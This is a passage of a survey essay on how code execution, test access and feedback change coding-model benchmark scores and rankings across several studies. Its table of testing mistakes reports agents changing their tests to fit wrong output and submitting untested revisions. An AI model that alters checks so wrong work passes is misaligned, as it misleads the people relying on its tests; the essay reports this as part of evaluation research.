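In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) looked for a type of error that ordinary tests miss. One of their 24 tasks is to write a function that refunds an order. The function credits the customer, then marks the order as refunded, and a normal run gives the right result. But if the server restarts between the two steps and the database has already saved the credit, an operator who runs the job again refunds the customer twice.

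Ten models, including Claude Sonnet 5, each wrote ten solutions to every task from a plain request. Of these 2,400 solutions, 85% worked in a normal run. Mahmud and colleagues then crashed the working solutions just before each database write, file write and email. In 39% of the working solutions, at least one crash left the data half-updated. An agent that ran its code and saw the correct result would have had no reason to revise these programs.

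The strong models could write safe code when they knew about the problem. Mahmud and colleagues gave all ten models 265 unsafe solutions to repair, telling them that the process could be killed at any point and that testing had found the code unsafe. Some versions of the feedback added warnings from a simple code check or the exact crash that caused the failure. The strong models repaired nearly all the unsafe code, but on their first attempt they often wrote safe code only when asked. Without that request, neither the task nor a normal run made clear that the code had to be safe if the process was killed.

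Asking a model to improve its code without running it is much less useful. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) gave four models 50 data-science coding tasks and then asked for improvements eleven times in a row. Some requests were vague, such as "make it better", and others asked for faster or more readable code. The models never saw the results of running their code. The stronger models did best on their first answer. Claude Sonnet 4's first answers solved 90% of the tasks in the version of the experiment that asked for faster code. Pass rates then fell quickly, often to almost zero by the fourth answer. Under vague requests, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length.

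The experiment is harsher than a normal conversation, because from the second turn on the model was given only its previous answer and the request to improve it. Without the original task, it could easily rename or remove something the tests relied on. The drop to zero is therefore a poor estimate of what happens when a user types "improve this" in a chat that still contains the task.

One sequence does show how running the code would have helped. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct plotting program on its first attempt and kept it working through the fourth. The fifth version failed because it called a function that did not exist, and the sixth because a string had no closing quotation marks. The seventh worked again. Running either failed version would have exposed its error immediately, but the model kept rewriting the program without running it.

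### When the model has to write its own tests

Outside a benchmark, there may be no tests to run. The agent can still learn from compiler errors and crashes, which it can recognize without knowing the right answer. But to detect a wrong result, it has to work out the right one itself, from the same understanding of the task that it used to write the code. If it misread the task, its test can contain the same mistake.

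Instructions to test more carefully do little to solve this. One comparison tried 26 instructions about testing on agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to implement the Zstandard (Zstd) compression format in Rust from its specification. The comparison included formal verification tools, several kinds of randomised testing and no instruction at all, with 80 runs per instruction at each of two levels of reasoning effort. No instruction was far better than the rest, measured by the share of runs that passed every hidden test. Agents with no instruction about testing did well above average, and those told to "make no mistakes" did about as well.

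The agents usually wrote the ordinary tests they would have written anyway and added a few superficial checks with the requested tool. Many of the tests could not have caught the likely errors. Zstd can split data into four streams, and some agents tested this with four identical streams, so a program that mixed the streams up would still pass. Others tested bit order with a sequence that reads the same in both directions.

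Fuzzing had similar problems. Most agents fed the program random bytes, which it rejected as invalid before reaching the difficult code. Only 10 of 160 fuzzing runs generated random inputs with a valid structure, but half of those found real bugs. Agents scored highest when given short instructions on the specific weaknesses, such as to choose asymmetric examples, though the differences among the top scores were small enough that they could be due to chance.

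Agents told to use test-driven development scored below average. In this method, a programmer writes a small test, checks that it fails, writes just enough code to pass it, tidies up and repeats. These agents wrote about twice as many tests as agents without instructions, but were more likely to leave out the hard cases.

*TDD inside the agent loop*, an article by a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, reached a similar result on a much smaller scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs for a small, a medium and a large business task, with and without test-driven instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the solutions without being told how Sonnet had produced them. Across five batches, the solutions written without the instructions often ranked slightly higher. A stronger version of the instructions produced both the best and the worst solution in its batch. This is weak evidence,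 partly because three of the five batches compared new test-driven solutions to the medium task with the same two solutions written without the instructions.

The individual programs are more informative than the rankings. In the medium task, turning raw records into a report, one test-driven solution added the number of employees to a total in dollars. The agent had written a test that required this wrong total, so running it could only confirm the mistake. An ordinary solution made the same error with no test covering it, so writing tests first did not cause the misunderstanding, but did not reveal it either.

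Test-driven runs used about 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens as runs without test-driven instructions. The difference in price was smaller, because the count includes text that the model reread from a cache at a lower rate. The agents without test-driven instructions also wrote and ran tests, since every run had to reach at least 80% test coverage. Both experiments therefore measure the value of advice about how to test, not what an agent would lose if it could not run its code at all.

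## Does letting models run code change their ranking?

Running code usually raises scores, but a model overtakes a higher-scoring one only if it gains more, by a margin larger than the original gap between them. A rank reversal is a pair of models whose order differs between two set-ups. Six models form 15 pairs, so the number of reversed pairs out of 15 measures how much the ranking changed.

### Six models on engineering code

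Hamdi and colleagues (November 2026) gave the same models the same tasks with and without the ability to run code. The tasks come from finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how a structure bends, stretches or vibrates. The engineer divides the structure into many small pieces, called elements, and a program solves the equations for all of them together.

The study has 17 tasks. In each, the model receives the first line of a Python function and a detailed description of what the function should calculate. Some tasks come in two or three versions, which supply all, some or none of the helper functions that the reference program uses. The evaluators run the model's function on fixed inputs, and a trial succeeds only if all the results agree with those of the reference program.

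Fifteen models gave five single answers to each task, or 85 answers per model. Their pass@1 ranged from 32.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 87.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. Pass rates varied just as widely between tasks. One task asks for a triangular mesh on a disc, and fourteen models solved it in all five trials. Another asks for the formulas that describe how a particular triangular element deforms, and only four of 75 answers solved it.

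Six of the models did the same tasks, again five times each, in two harnesses, SimpleAgent and OpenHands. Hamdi and colleagues wrote SimpleAgent, which lets the model run Python code or submit and which accepts a submission only if the latest run ended without an error. OpenHands adds a command line, file editing, a web browser and delegation to other agents. Both allowed up to two million tokens, 200 steps and two hours per trial. The table shows each model's pass@3, with its rank in brackets.

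| Model | Single answer | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% (1) | 96.5% (1) | 91.2% (1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1% (2) | 85.3% (2=) | 88.2% (2) |
| Kimi K3 | 81.8% (3) | 85.3% (2=) | 72.9% (4) |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.2% (4) | 78.2% (6) | 71.2% (5) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6% (5) | 80.6% (4) | 76.5% (3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4% (6) | 80.0% (5) | 67.6% (6) |

Letting models run code changes the lower places in the ranking more than the top two. Claude Opus 5 is always first, and Sol is always second or tied for second. Two of the 15 pairs of models reverse order between single answers and SimpleAgent, with Luna and DeepSeek both overtaking GLM-5.2, while Sol and Kimi K3 become tied. Two pairs also reverse with OpenHands, where Luna overtakes GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The gap between first and last is 41 points for single answers, 24 with OpenHands and 18 with SimpleAgent.

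Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass@1 on single answers, but Hamdi and colleagues did not run them alone in either harness. The study therefore doesn't show whether running code would change the order of the best models.

### What five trials can support

With five trials, a task's pass@3 can only be 0%, 60%, 90% or 100%. Averaged over 17 tasks, one extra success adds 3.5 points if it is the task's first, 1.8 if it is the second and 0.6 if it is the third. GLM-5.2 leads Luna by 0.6 points on single answers, a gap that one success could produce. With SimpleAgent, Luna leads DeepSeek by 0.6 points and DeepSeek leads GLM-5.2 by 1.8. The order of the last three places is close to random.

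The ranking also depends on the measure. Luna overtakes GLM-5.2 only on pass@3. GLM-5.2 stays ahead on pass^3 and on pass@1, where it leads 60.0% to 57.6% with SimpleAgent and 57.6% to 56.5% with OpenHands. With SimpleAgent, Luna's pass@3 rose by ten points while its pass^3 slipped from 38.8% to 38.2%, so it solved more tasks at least once but did not become more consistent. Luna's lead over Kimi K3 with OpenHands is better supported because it appears on all three measures.

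DeepSeek changed the most, doubling its successes from 28 of 85 to 56 of 85 with SimpleAgent. Judging from the results on each task, rerunning the same trials would shift these models' pass@1 by about three or four points (one standard error), so chance cannot explain a rise of 33 points. But DeepSeek's lead over GLM-5.2 with SimpleAgent is only 5.9 points on pass@1, with a standard error of about five, so although DeepSeek clearly caught up, it may not have passed GLM-5.2.

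Opus 5's first place is also less secure than it looks. It leads on all three measures in all three set-ups, but with OpenHands it had 72 successes to Sol's 70, and it would take many more trials to tell whether a lead that small is real. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that distinguishing similar agents that use the same model takes roughly 39 to 113 runs of each on the task it studied.

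The finite element study also has too few tasks, and running more trials would not fix that. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks in unfamiliar codebases, rerunning the agents barely changed the scores, and most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks. The finite element study has 17 tasks but only 11 distinct problems, because four appear in several versions. A different set of engineering problems could easily change the ranking below the top two.

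### Why some models gained more than others

Weaker models have more failures to fix, which partly explains DeepSeek's rise. It failed 57 of its 85 single answers, while Opus 5 failed only 18. On a task about vibrations in a bar, DeepSeek went from no successes in five single answers to five in five with SimpleAgent. But GLM-5.2 and Luna failed 36 and 39 single answers and gained only two and three successes with SimpleAgent, while Kimi K3 failed fewer than either and gained nine.

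Some models also did worse on some tasks. Across the 102 combinations of six models and 17 tasks, SimpleAgent raised the number of successes in 41 and lowered it in 12, while OpenHands raised it in 31 and lowered it in 18. Most of the gains were on tasks that the model had sometimes solved with a single answer. The exceptions were ten of SimpleAgent's gains and nine of OpenHands', where the model had never solved the task that way.

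An agent can fail in two ways. It can submit a wrong program, or it can reach its limit on tokens or time without submitting anything. Adding up each model's 170 trials in the two harnesses shows how differently the models failed:

| Model | Correct program | Wrong program | No submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 145 | 19 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 134 | 26 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 107 | 37 | 26 |
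| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 | 68 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94 | 59 | 17 |

Luna almost always finished, but it submitted more wrong programs than any other model. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 often ran out of tokens. On one task about how bonded surfaces pull apart, all five of Kimi K3's single answers succeeded, but all five of its OpenHands trials ran out of tokens before it submitted anything. Luna therefore moved above Kimi K3 with OpenHands partly because of the two-million-token limit, and a higher limit might have put Kimi K3 back ahead.

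Most of these unfinished trials came from OpenHands, where 83 of 510 trials hit a limit, compared with nine of 510 in SimpleAgent. Of the programs that agents submitted, 76% were correct in OpenHands and 71% in SimpleAgent. This comparison overstates OpenHands' advantage if the unfinished trials were mostly on the harder tasks. OpenHands agents also had internet access, and some downloaded files from the public repository of an earlier version of the benchmark, though that version had different tasks. The two harnesses differ in so many ways that Hamdi and colleagues do not attribute the gap to any one difference.

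Running out of budget does not explain every loss. On a task about vibrations in a three-dimensional solid, Luna succeeded with all five single answers but failed all five OpenHands trials, even though it submitted a program each time.

### Wrong programs that passed their authors' tests

Agents checked their own programs before submitting, but many still submitted wrong ones. Hamdi and colleagues studied all 249 wrong submissions, 146 from SimpleAgent and 103 from OpenHands. Three language models read the record of each trial and sorted its testing mistakes into six categories, which the researchers had developed by reading failed trials. A fourth model decided the 145 cases in which the three disagreed. A submission could fall into several categories.

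| Mistake in the agent's testing | Submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tested too few kinds of case | 182 (73%) | Sol tested a vibration program only on a cube aligned with the axes, and it failed on a distorted mesh |
| Checked only general properties | 175 (70%) | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix as a sign that its whole method was right |
| Repeated the program's error in the test | 71 (29%) | Kimi K3 misread a material property and used the same misreading to work out the expected results |
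| Changed the test to fit the program | 30 (12%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
| Changed the program after the last test | 15 (6%) | Luna revised a formula after passing its tests and submitted the untested version |
| Allowed too large an error | 11 (4%) | Luna's test would have accepted a displacement of zero |

The two most common mistakes occurred together in 55% of the wrong submissions. A cube aligned with the axes is the easiest shape to calculate, so a program can handle it correctly and still make errors with distorted elements. Symmetry is also a weak test, because many wrong matrices are symmetric. Luna made ten of the 15 untested revisions. Fourteen of the 15 happened in SimpleAgent, which checks that the latest run ended without an error but does not check whether the submitted program is the one that ran.

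These percentages cover only the failures. Successful agents may have tested just as narrowly but written correct programs, so the percentages do not measure how often narrow testing leads to a wrong submission.

Hamdi and colleagues also measured test-writing separately, by asking all 15 models for tests that accept a correct program and reject faulty ones. This ranking differed from the one for writing programs. GPT-6 Astra came first with 82.6%, while Claude Fable 5.1, the best at writing programs, scored 49.9%. Skill at writing tests also didn't predict which models would gain from running code. Luna came third at writing tests but gained little in either harness, while DeepSeek came second to last but gained the most. One likely reason is that the prompts specified which behaviour to test, whereas an agent has to decide that for itself. The most common mistake in the failed submissions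 was a poor choice of cases.

In an extra experiment, GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs, and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them without seeing the source code and decided when to submit. A second version swapped the roles. In one of its trials, Fable wrote a program for a rubber-like material that reproduced a known exact solution almost perfectly. Astra then tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one formula, which left four failures. Astra's next tests showed that shifting the whole boundary sideways moved an interior point by the wrong amount. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and the third version of the program passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the benchmark.

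When Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, pass^3 was 88.8%, the highest in the study. Their single answers reached 68.8% and 79.4%, respectively. But neither model ran alone in SimpleAgent, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from having a separate tester and how much from running code.

### A tie that became a 16-point gap

The finite element study used the same two harnesses for all six models, whereas *Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that each moved to a different harness. Its benchmark, OfficeEval, has 200 tasks from the practical part of China's national computer skills exam. The model writes code to edit a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file, for example by adding a three-column layout and a watermark. Software checks the file against the exam's marking scheme and gives partial credit, so the score is the average percentage of points earned.

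When seven models gave single answers, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 36.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.82, 95% interval −3.5 to 4.4 points). These two models then worked as agents, Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness.

| Model and setting | Word | Excel | PowerPoint | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, single answer | 41.6% | 44.9% | 24.0% | 36.6% |
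| GPT-5.5, single answer | 30.2% | 55.9% | 23.2% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 42.3% | 66.3% | 50.7% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 57.4% | 82.2% | 67.0% | 68.8% |

Despite the overall tie, the ranking reversed on Word tasks. Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 11 points with single answers but trailed it by 15 as an agent, because Claude Code added less than a point to Opus 4.7's score while Codex added 27 to GPT-5.5's, nearly doubling it. Lv and colleagues suggest that Word tasks depend on knowing exact font and style names, which repeated debugging cannot supply. That fits Claude Code's result but does not explain why Codex gained so much on the same tasks.

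Most of the gain came from programs that no longer crashed. Only 57% to 62% of the single-answer programs ran without an error, compared with 98% to 99% of the agents' programs. The remaining losses were mostly due to wrong details, such as a colour value or the name of a chart layout. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored lower than its own single answers on 23 of the 200 tasks, sometimes because revising broke a document that had been working.

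Lv and colleagues warn against crediting the gains to debugging alone, because several conditions changed at once. The agents received error messages, could keep repairing their work and had a harness to organise it. They could also control Microsoft Office directly, while the single answers had to use a few Python libraries that lack some PowerPoint features. The single-answer prompts included screenshots and prepared instructions, but the agents received only the raw exam paper and files.

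The comparison between the two models has the same problem. Each ran in only one harness, so the 16-point gap could come from GPT-5.5, from Codex or from how well they suit each other. Running both models in both harnesses would help to separate these explanations. The experiment does show that a tie on single answers did not predict a tie between the two products.

### Chip design, where tools lowered most scores

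Running code can also lower a model's score. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) tested models on Verilog, a language engineers use to describe the circuits on a chip. Without tools, each model received all the project's files in the prompt and answered once. With tools, it received only the task description and had to find the files itself, edit them with Linux commands, and compile and simulate its design. Three of the seven models below scored higher with tools and four scored lower, one of them by less than half a point. Yubeaton and colleagues also tried more detailed instructions on four of the models.

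| Model | No tools | Basic agent | Change | Agent with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.39% | 42.39% | −5.00 | 47.61% |
| GPT Codex-5.3 | 41.96% | 45.65% | +3.69 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.74% | 43.48% | +6.74 | not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.05% | 21.74% | −12.31 | 25.00% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.17% | 28.26% | +1.09 | 27.17% |
| MiniMax | 23.91% | 23.55% | −0.36 | not tested |
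| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.39% | 16.30% | −1.09 | 20.65% |

Four of the 21 pairs of models change order between no tools and the basic agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro drops from first to third, behind Codex-5.3 and Opus 4.6, and Kimi K2.5 falls behind GLM-4.7 and MiniMax.

The paper also has a "Non-Agentic" column, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 58.61%. Comparing that figure with the agent scores exaggerates how much tools lower scores, because it comes from different problems. Pinckney, Deng and colleagues (2025), who created the benchmark, explain in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* that the non-agentic set contains only easy and medium problems, while the agentic set also has hard ones. When they gave models both sets as single-answer problems, without tools, GPT-4.1 scored eight points lower on the agentic set.

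Many of the losses came from failures to operate the agent loop, which cannot happen when a model gives a single answer. In the basic agent, 39% of Kimi K2.5's runs crashed, compared with 9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a random-number generator, fixed a compiler error and then simulated the circuit. The simulator printed so many lines that the conversation exceeded the model's limit of about a million tokens, which ended the run.

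Under the detailed instructions, the model had to read every file, write a plan, make only the planned changes, check them and finish. These instructions cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's crashes from 9.1% to 1.7% and returned its score to what it had been without tools. Kimi K2.5 still crashed in a quarter of its runs and recovered only about three of the 12 points it had lost. Yubeaton and colleagues report that the instructions helped every model they tried, but GLM-4.7's score fell by a point. Extra checking tools made little further difference.

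Gemini 3.1 Pro used the simulator more often in its successful runs than in its failed ones (27% against 8% with the basic agent). Simulation may not have caused the successes, since a model may be more likely to reach simulation when its design is already good. GLM-4.7 simulated its design in 97% of runs but solved only 28% of the problems.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. A breakdown by difficulty gives Gemini 3.1 Pro's basic agent at least 62% on easy problems, 48.7% on medium ones and 51.2% on hard ones, yet its overall score is 42.39%. An overall score cannot be lower than all of its parts, so either the two sets of figures measure different things or one of them is wrong. If the breakdown is right, using tools did not lower Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, and it may not have fallen from first place.

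Later work on the same benchmark shows that a well-designed revision loop can help a great deal. In *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026), a GPT-5.3 agent that kept revising its designs reached 100% on every category it attempted. The agent in *ChipArc* (2026) passed 182 of 302 non-agentic problems with its first draft and 286 after repairs. Each experiment used only one model, so they can't show whether tools change the ranking, but they make it unlikely that tools generally harm Verilog work.

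### When the order holds and when it moves

A larger comparison, *QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the original gap between two models matters. It gave 17 models 400 tasks, each to write a program that carries out a described stock-trading strategy. The program had to run on historical prices, make at least one trade and match the description, as judged by a language model. Each model gave a single answer in one setting, and in a second had up to ten attempts, with an error report after each failure.

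Claude Opus 4.6 led in both settings, with 75.8% for single answers and 97.5% with repairs. Of the 136 pairs of models, 13 reversed order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from sixth to second, and GPT-5.2-Codex fell from fourth to eighth. All 13 reversals were among the 28 pairs whose single-answer scores were less than eight points apart. Some of these close pairs might have swapped places even if the researchers had simply repeated the single-answer test, because a score near 65% on 400 tasks has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

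A model can lose a wide lead on single answers when models are allowed to run code. In the finite element study, GLM-5.2 led DeepSeek by 22 points on pass@3 with single answers but lost that lead in SimpleAgent. In the Verilog study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-point lead over Opus 4.6 disappeared in the basic agent. Single answers don't test whether a model can learn from an error message, manage its budget or keep a long session under control.

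Models can differ more on these skills than on writing the first draft. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five independent attempts with five attempts in which the model saw details of the tests it had failed. It tested four models on 40 problems from HumanEval Pro, where the model writes a simple function and then uses it to solve a harder problem. The gap between the best and worst model was 10.8 points with independent attempts and 51.7 points with feedback. Across HumanEval Pro and a similar benchmark, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the code that had just failed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same code.

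This is the opposite of the finite element result, where the gap between best and worst shrank. Feedback narrows the gap when the weaker model can act on the feedback, as DeepSeek V4 Flash did, and widens the gap when it can't. In the trading benchmark, repairs narrowed the range among the top eight models from 16 points to 8. But the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, rose only from 7.8% to 14.2% in ten attempts, and the gap between first and last grew from 68 points to 83.

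Yen and colleagues also measured how much performance is lost when a model is chosen with a test that doesn't match how it will be used. They picked the best of the four models on ten HumanEval Pro problems, then let it work with feedback on problems they had set aside. When they chose by independent attempts, the chosen model solved 70.8% of the set-aside problems on average. When they chose by three attempts with feedback, it solved 96.8%, and the selection cost less. The direction of this difference is clear, but its size is uncertain because the study had only four models and 40 problems (the 95% interval runs from 7 to 45 points).

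The top of a ranking can change even when the overall order stays similar. *CypherTurn* (2026) tested 14 models on long conversations about a database. In one setting the models built on correct earlier steps, and in the other they built on their own. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order, but a few leading models did enough worse when building on their own steps to change the top of the leaderboard. *When Benchmarks Talk* (2025) found that some models moved four places on LiveCodeBench problems between a fixed prompt and a conversation with feedback.

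A single-answer ranking is a reasonable way to rule out models that are far behind, provided that all the models will later work in the same harness with enough budget to finish. It doesn't reliably separate the top models, which are often only a few points apart. Those models need to be tested in the loop that the user will run. Counting crashes, unfinished runs and repeated answers alongside the scores helps to show whether a low score comes from the code a model writes or from how it handles the loop.

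## What changes when a model can see the tests or submit to a grading server?

A model that runs its code needs correct answers to check its output against, and tests can supply them. Some evaluators give the model only a description of the task. Others let it submit its program for grading and see the result, or show it the tests used to score it.

### Six levels of access

A small task from METR's *Research Update* shows what a model can learn at each level. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, published the study in August 2025. The task is to write a JavaScript function that extracts part of a text by counting visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. The written request gives the function's three inputs (the text, a start position and an end position) and a link to related code. It doesn't mention negative positions, but the project's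 tests check them. Extracting from −5 to −2 in "hello" should give "hel", because negative positions count back from the end of the text.

| Level of access | What the model receives | What it learns about negative positions |
|---|---|---|
| Specification only | The written request | Nothing, so it has to guess |
| Sample tests | A few examples, such as "hello" from 0 to 3 gives "hel" | Nothing, unless an example happens to include one |
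| Its own tests | The results of tests that it writes and runs | Whether the function does what the model expected |
| Verdict from hidden tests | Pass or fail | That something is wrong, if the function mishandles them |
| Names or details of failed tests | A name such as "supports providing negative indices", perhaps with the input and the correct output | That they matter and, with details, that −5 to −2 should give "hel" |
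| Full test files | All 26 tests, before it starts | Every case that affects the score |

Verdicts, test details and test files all come from someone who already knows the right answers. Tests the model writes itself can repeat the mistake in its program, as the finite element study showed. METR's agent could write and run tests but never saw the project's own tests. Its function still handled negative positions, perhaps because JavaScript's built-in slicing treats them the same way.

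An evaluator may have good reason to withhold the tests. In SlopCodeBench, where agents repeatedly extend their own programs, the model sees the examples in the specification but no test suite. Snorkel AI explains that the benchmark partly tests whether an agent can think of obvious edge cases, and a test file would list them.

### Results from some tests or from all of them

*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) includes an early comparison of these levels. It used 1,140 Python problems with an average of 5.6 tests each and gave models up to ten turns to solve each one. After each failure, the model received the results of only some of the tests in one setting and all of them in another. The table shows the share of problems that six of the models, all now several generations old, eventually solved.

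| Model | Single answer | Results of some tests | Results of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.8% | 60.5% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.0% | 56.7% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4 | 46.0% | 60.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4% | 56.2% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 41.6% | 45.5% | 46.1% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 32.9% | 39.9% | 47.5% |

GPT-4, the oldest of the three OpenAI models, moved from third place on single answers to first when the models saw all the test results. It went from 4.8 points behind GPT-4o to 2.9 points ahead, a change that is unlikely to be due to chance on 1,140 problems. Four of the 15 pairs of models changed order between single answers and full test results, but only one pair did when the models saw some of the results. DeepSeek-Coder gained almost nothing from the additional tests, so it seems to have had trouble using their results.

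GPT-4o still came first on a measure that rewards solving a problem in fewer turns. A user who stops after one or two error messages might therefore prefer GPT-4o, while one who lets the model keep trying might prefer GPT-4.

These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the same tests provided both the feedback and the score. A model that saw all the results could keep changing its program until every test passed, and no separate tests checked whether the program was correct in general.

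Han and colleagues also tried giving models more help than tests provide. GPT-4o compared the model's code with the correct solution and explained what to fix, as an expert colleague might. With this help, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a small model, solved 82.8% of the problems, while GPT-4o solved 50.8% with single answers. A table that left out these conditions would wrongly make the small model look like the better programmer.

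### StaminaBench: 100 change requests in a row

Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much feedback helps over a much longer piece of work in *StaminaBench*. An agent builds a web server that stores records for an invented business, then has to keep it working through 100 requests for changes. In one scenario, the business is a coffee roaster with records of coffee batches and customer subscriptions. The specification lists every field with its type and limits. A batch, for example, has a weight, a roast date between 2020 and 2026, and a roast level of light, medium, dark or espresso.

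Other programs send the server requests over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use, to create, read, change or delete records. The benchmark also sends HTTP requests and checks only the replies, so the agent can organise the code in any way. Ordinary software, not a language model, generates the tests from an exact description of what the server should do at that point.

Each change request bundles about five changes. For example, one request in the coffee scenario is to add a grind preference to subscriptions, rename the weight field, allow longer country names, add a date for the last shipment and provide a count of all batches. The tests cover both old and new features, and their number grows from 20–30 at the start to more than 100 within about 30 requests. The strongest agents' programs reach about 6,000 lines.

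The benchmark runs all the tests after the initial build and after each change request. If any test fails, the agent receives feedback and may revise its code, up to twice in the standard set-up. If the server still fails after that, the scenario ends. In the version without feedback, the first failure ends the scenario. The score is the number of turns the agent passes in a row, including the initial build, so the maximum is 101. Each result is an average over 20 scenarios.

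The feedback comes at three levels of detail:

- Detailed feedback includes the request that went wrong, the server's reply and the correct reply. One message explains that the server accepted a coffee batch with an empty roast level when it should have rejected it.
- Medium feedback consists of the number of failed tests and their names, for example two out of 171.
- Minimal feedback tells the agent only that there are one or more issues.

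Sobal and colleagues tested seven open models, each in three or four harnesses. Without feedback, the agents failed almost at once. The best average was 6.2 turns, by GLM-5 in a simple harness called Mini-SWE, and four of the seven models never averaged more than 1.4. With detailed feedback and two retries, all 26 combinations of model and harness improved. In the OpenCode harness, GLM-5 went from 4.5 turns to 57.0, and Qwen3.5-122B reached 39.4 after averaging at most 3.2 without feedback in any harness. Both models lasted more than twelve times as long with feedback and retries.

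Counting turns makes the improvement look larger than it would on most benchmarks, because one failed turn ends the scenario. If GLM-5 had the same chance of passing every turn, an average of 4.5 turns would mean a pass rate of about 82% per turn, and 57.0 turns would mean almost 99%. Both measures are fair. Even with an 82% pass rate, someone who builds software through dozens of requests would hit a bug within the first few.

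Part of the gain comes from the retries and part from the information in the feedback. Minimal feedback helps to separate the two, since the agent may try again but learns only that something is wrong. GLM-5 averaged 10.7 turns with minimal feedback, about twice its result without retries but less than a fifth of its result with detailed feedback. Qwen3.5-122B's result was 14 times higher with detailed feedback than with minimal feedback (39.4 turns against 2.8). Sobal and colleagues summarise the gain from detailed over minimal feedback as 6 to 12 times. Neither model falls within that range, but nearly every model clearly did better with detailed feedback.

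### Why the details helped

The instructions are supposed to contain everything an agent needs to pass every test on the first attempt, so in principle the feedback adds nothing to the specification. It mostly helps the agent find rules it overlooked. For example, one rule requires the server to fill in the default when a request leaves out a field that has one, but to reject an explicitly empty value. Kimi K2.5 wrote a server for a food business that filled in the default in both cases. The agent would have had no reason to reread that rule until it saw in the feedback which empty value the server had accepted.

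Some of the gain may also come from flaws in the instructions. They require agents to return error code 409 when an action is allowed in a record's current state but another condition fails, such as a requirement that an order total be above zero. However, a sample of detailed feedback in the paper lists 400 as the expected code for this case, and the paper's general description of the tests also gives 400. If the real tests work this way, an agent that followed its instructions would fail and could learn why only from detailed feedback.

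Detailed feedback doesn't always lead to a repair. In a scenario with an activity log, any text was allowed as the activity type, but Devstral Small 2 wrote a server that accepted only "walk", "play", "feed" and "groom". The feedback quoted the server's error message, which included the invented rule, but the rule was still there after 11 attempts.

### Does the order of models change with the feedback?

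In OpenCode, GLM-5 led Qwen3.5-122B with both minimal and detailed feedback. In Mini-SWE, GLM-5 led without feedback, but with detailed feedback Qwen3.5-122B averaged 33.1 turns and GLM-5 averaged 15.1. This reversal is not reliable. Sobal and colleagues compared the two models scenario by scenario and found that a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.34), because some scenarios lasted only a few turns and others very many.

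StaminaBench gives strong evidence that feedback changes scores but only weak evidence that it changes rankings. *ConvCodeWorld* gives better evidence on rankings because it has far more tasks, but its models are older and its tasks much shorter. Neither study compares the best models of late 2026. Sobal and colleagues left out closed models because of the cost, which they put at about $22,700 for one full run with GPT-5.5.

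### Verdicts and limits on submissions

Programming contests have used hidden tests and verdicts for decades. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a team that submits a program learns whether it passed or how it failed, such as by giving a wrong answer or running too slowly. Each rejected submission adds 20 minutes to the team's time if the team later solves the problem, which discourages guessing.

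A benchmark that returns verdicts also needs to limit or penalize submissions, because a verdict can raise the score even if the model learns nothing from it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem and makes five independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the model gets a verdict on each attempt, it can stop when a program passes instead of guessing which of the five to hand in. Its score is then closer to pass@5 than to pass@1, and it may look much better than a model that had one submission.

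Repeated attempts often share the same mistake, so a bare pass/fail verdict helps less than it would if the attempts were independent. StaminaBench gives a rough idea of the difference. GLM-5's result without feedback corresponds to a failure rate of about 18% per turn. If its two retries had been independent of the first attempt, all three would have failed only about 0.6% of the time, and GLM-5 would have averaged about 75 turns with minimal feedback instead of the 10.7 it did. An agent that has misread a rule and is told only that something is wrong will often check its work against the same misreading.

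Verdicts also differ in how much information they give about a wrong answer, as in *PROBE* and Zhang and Kothari's study. Scores from judges that differ in this way are not comparable, even with the same limit on submissions.

### A finished program to query

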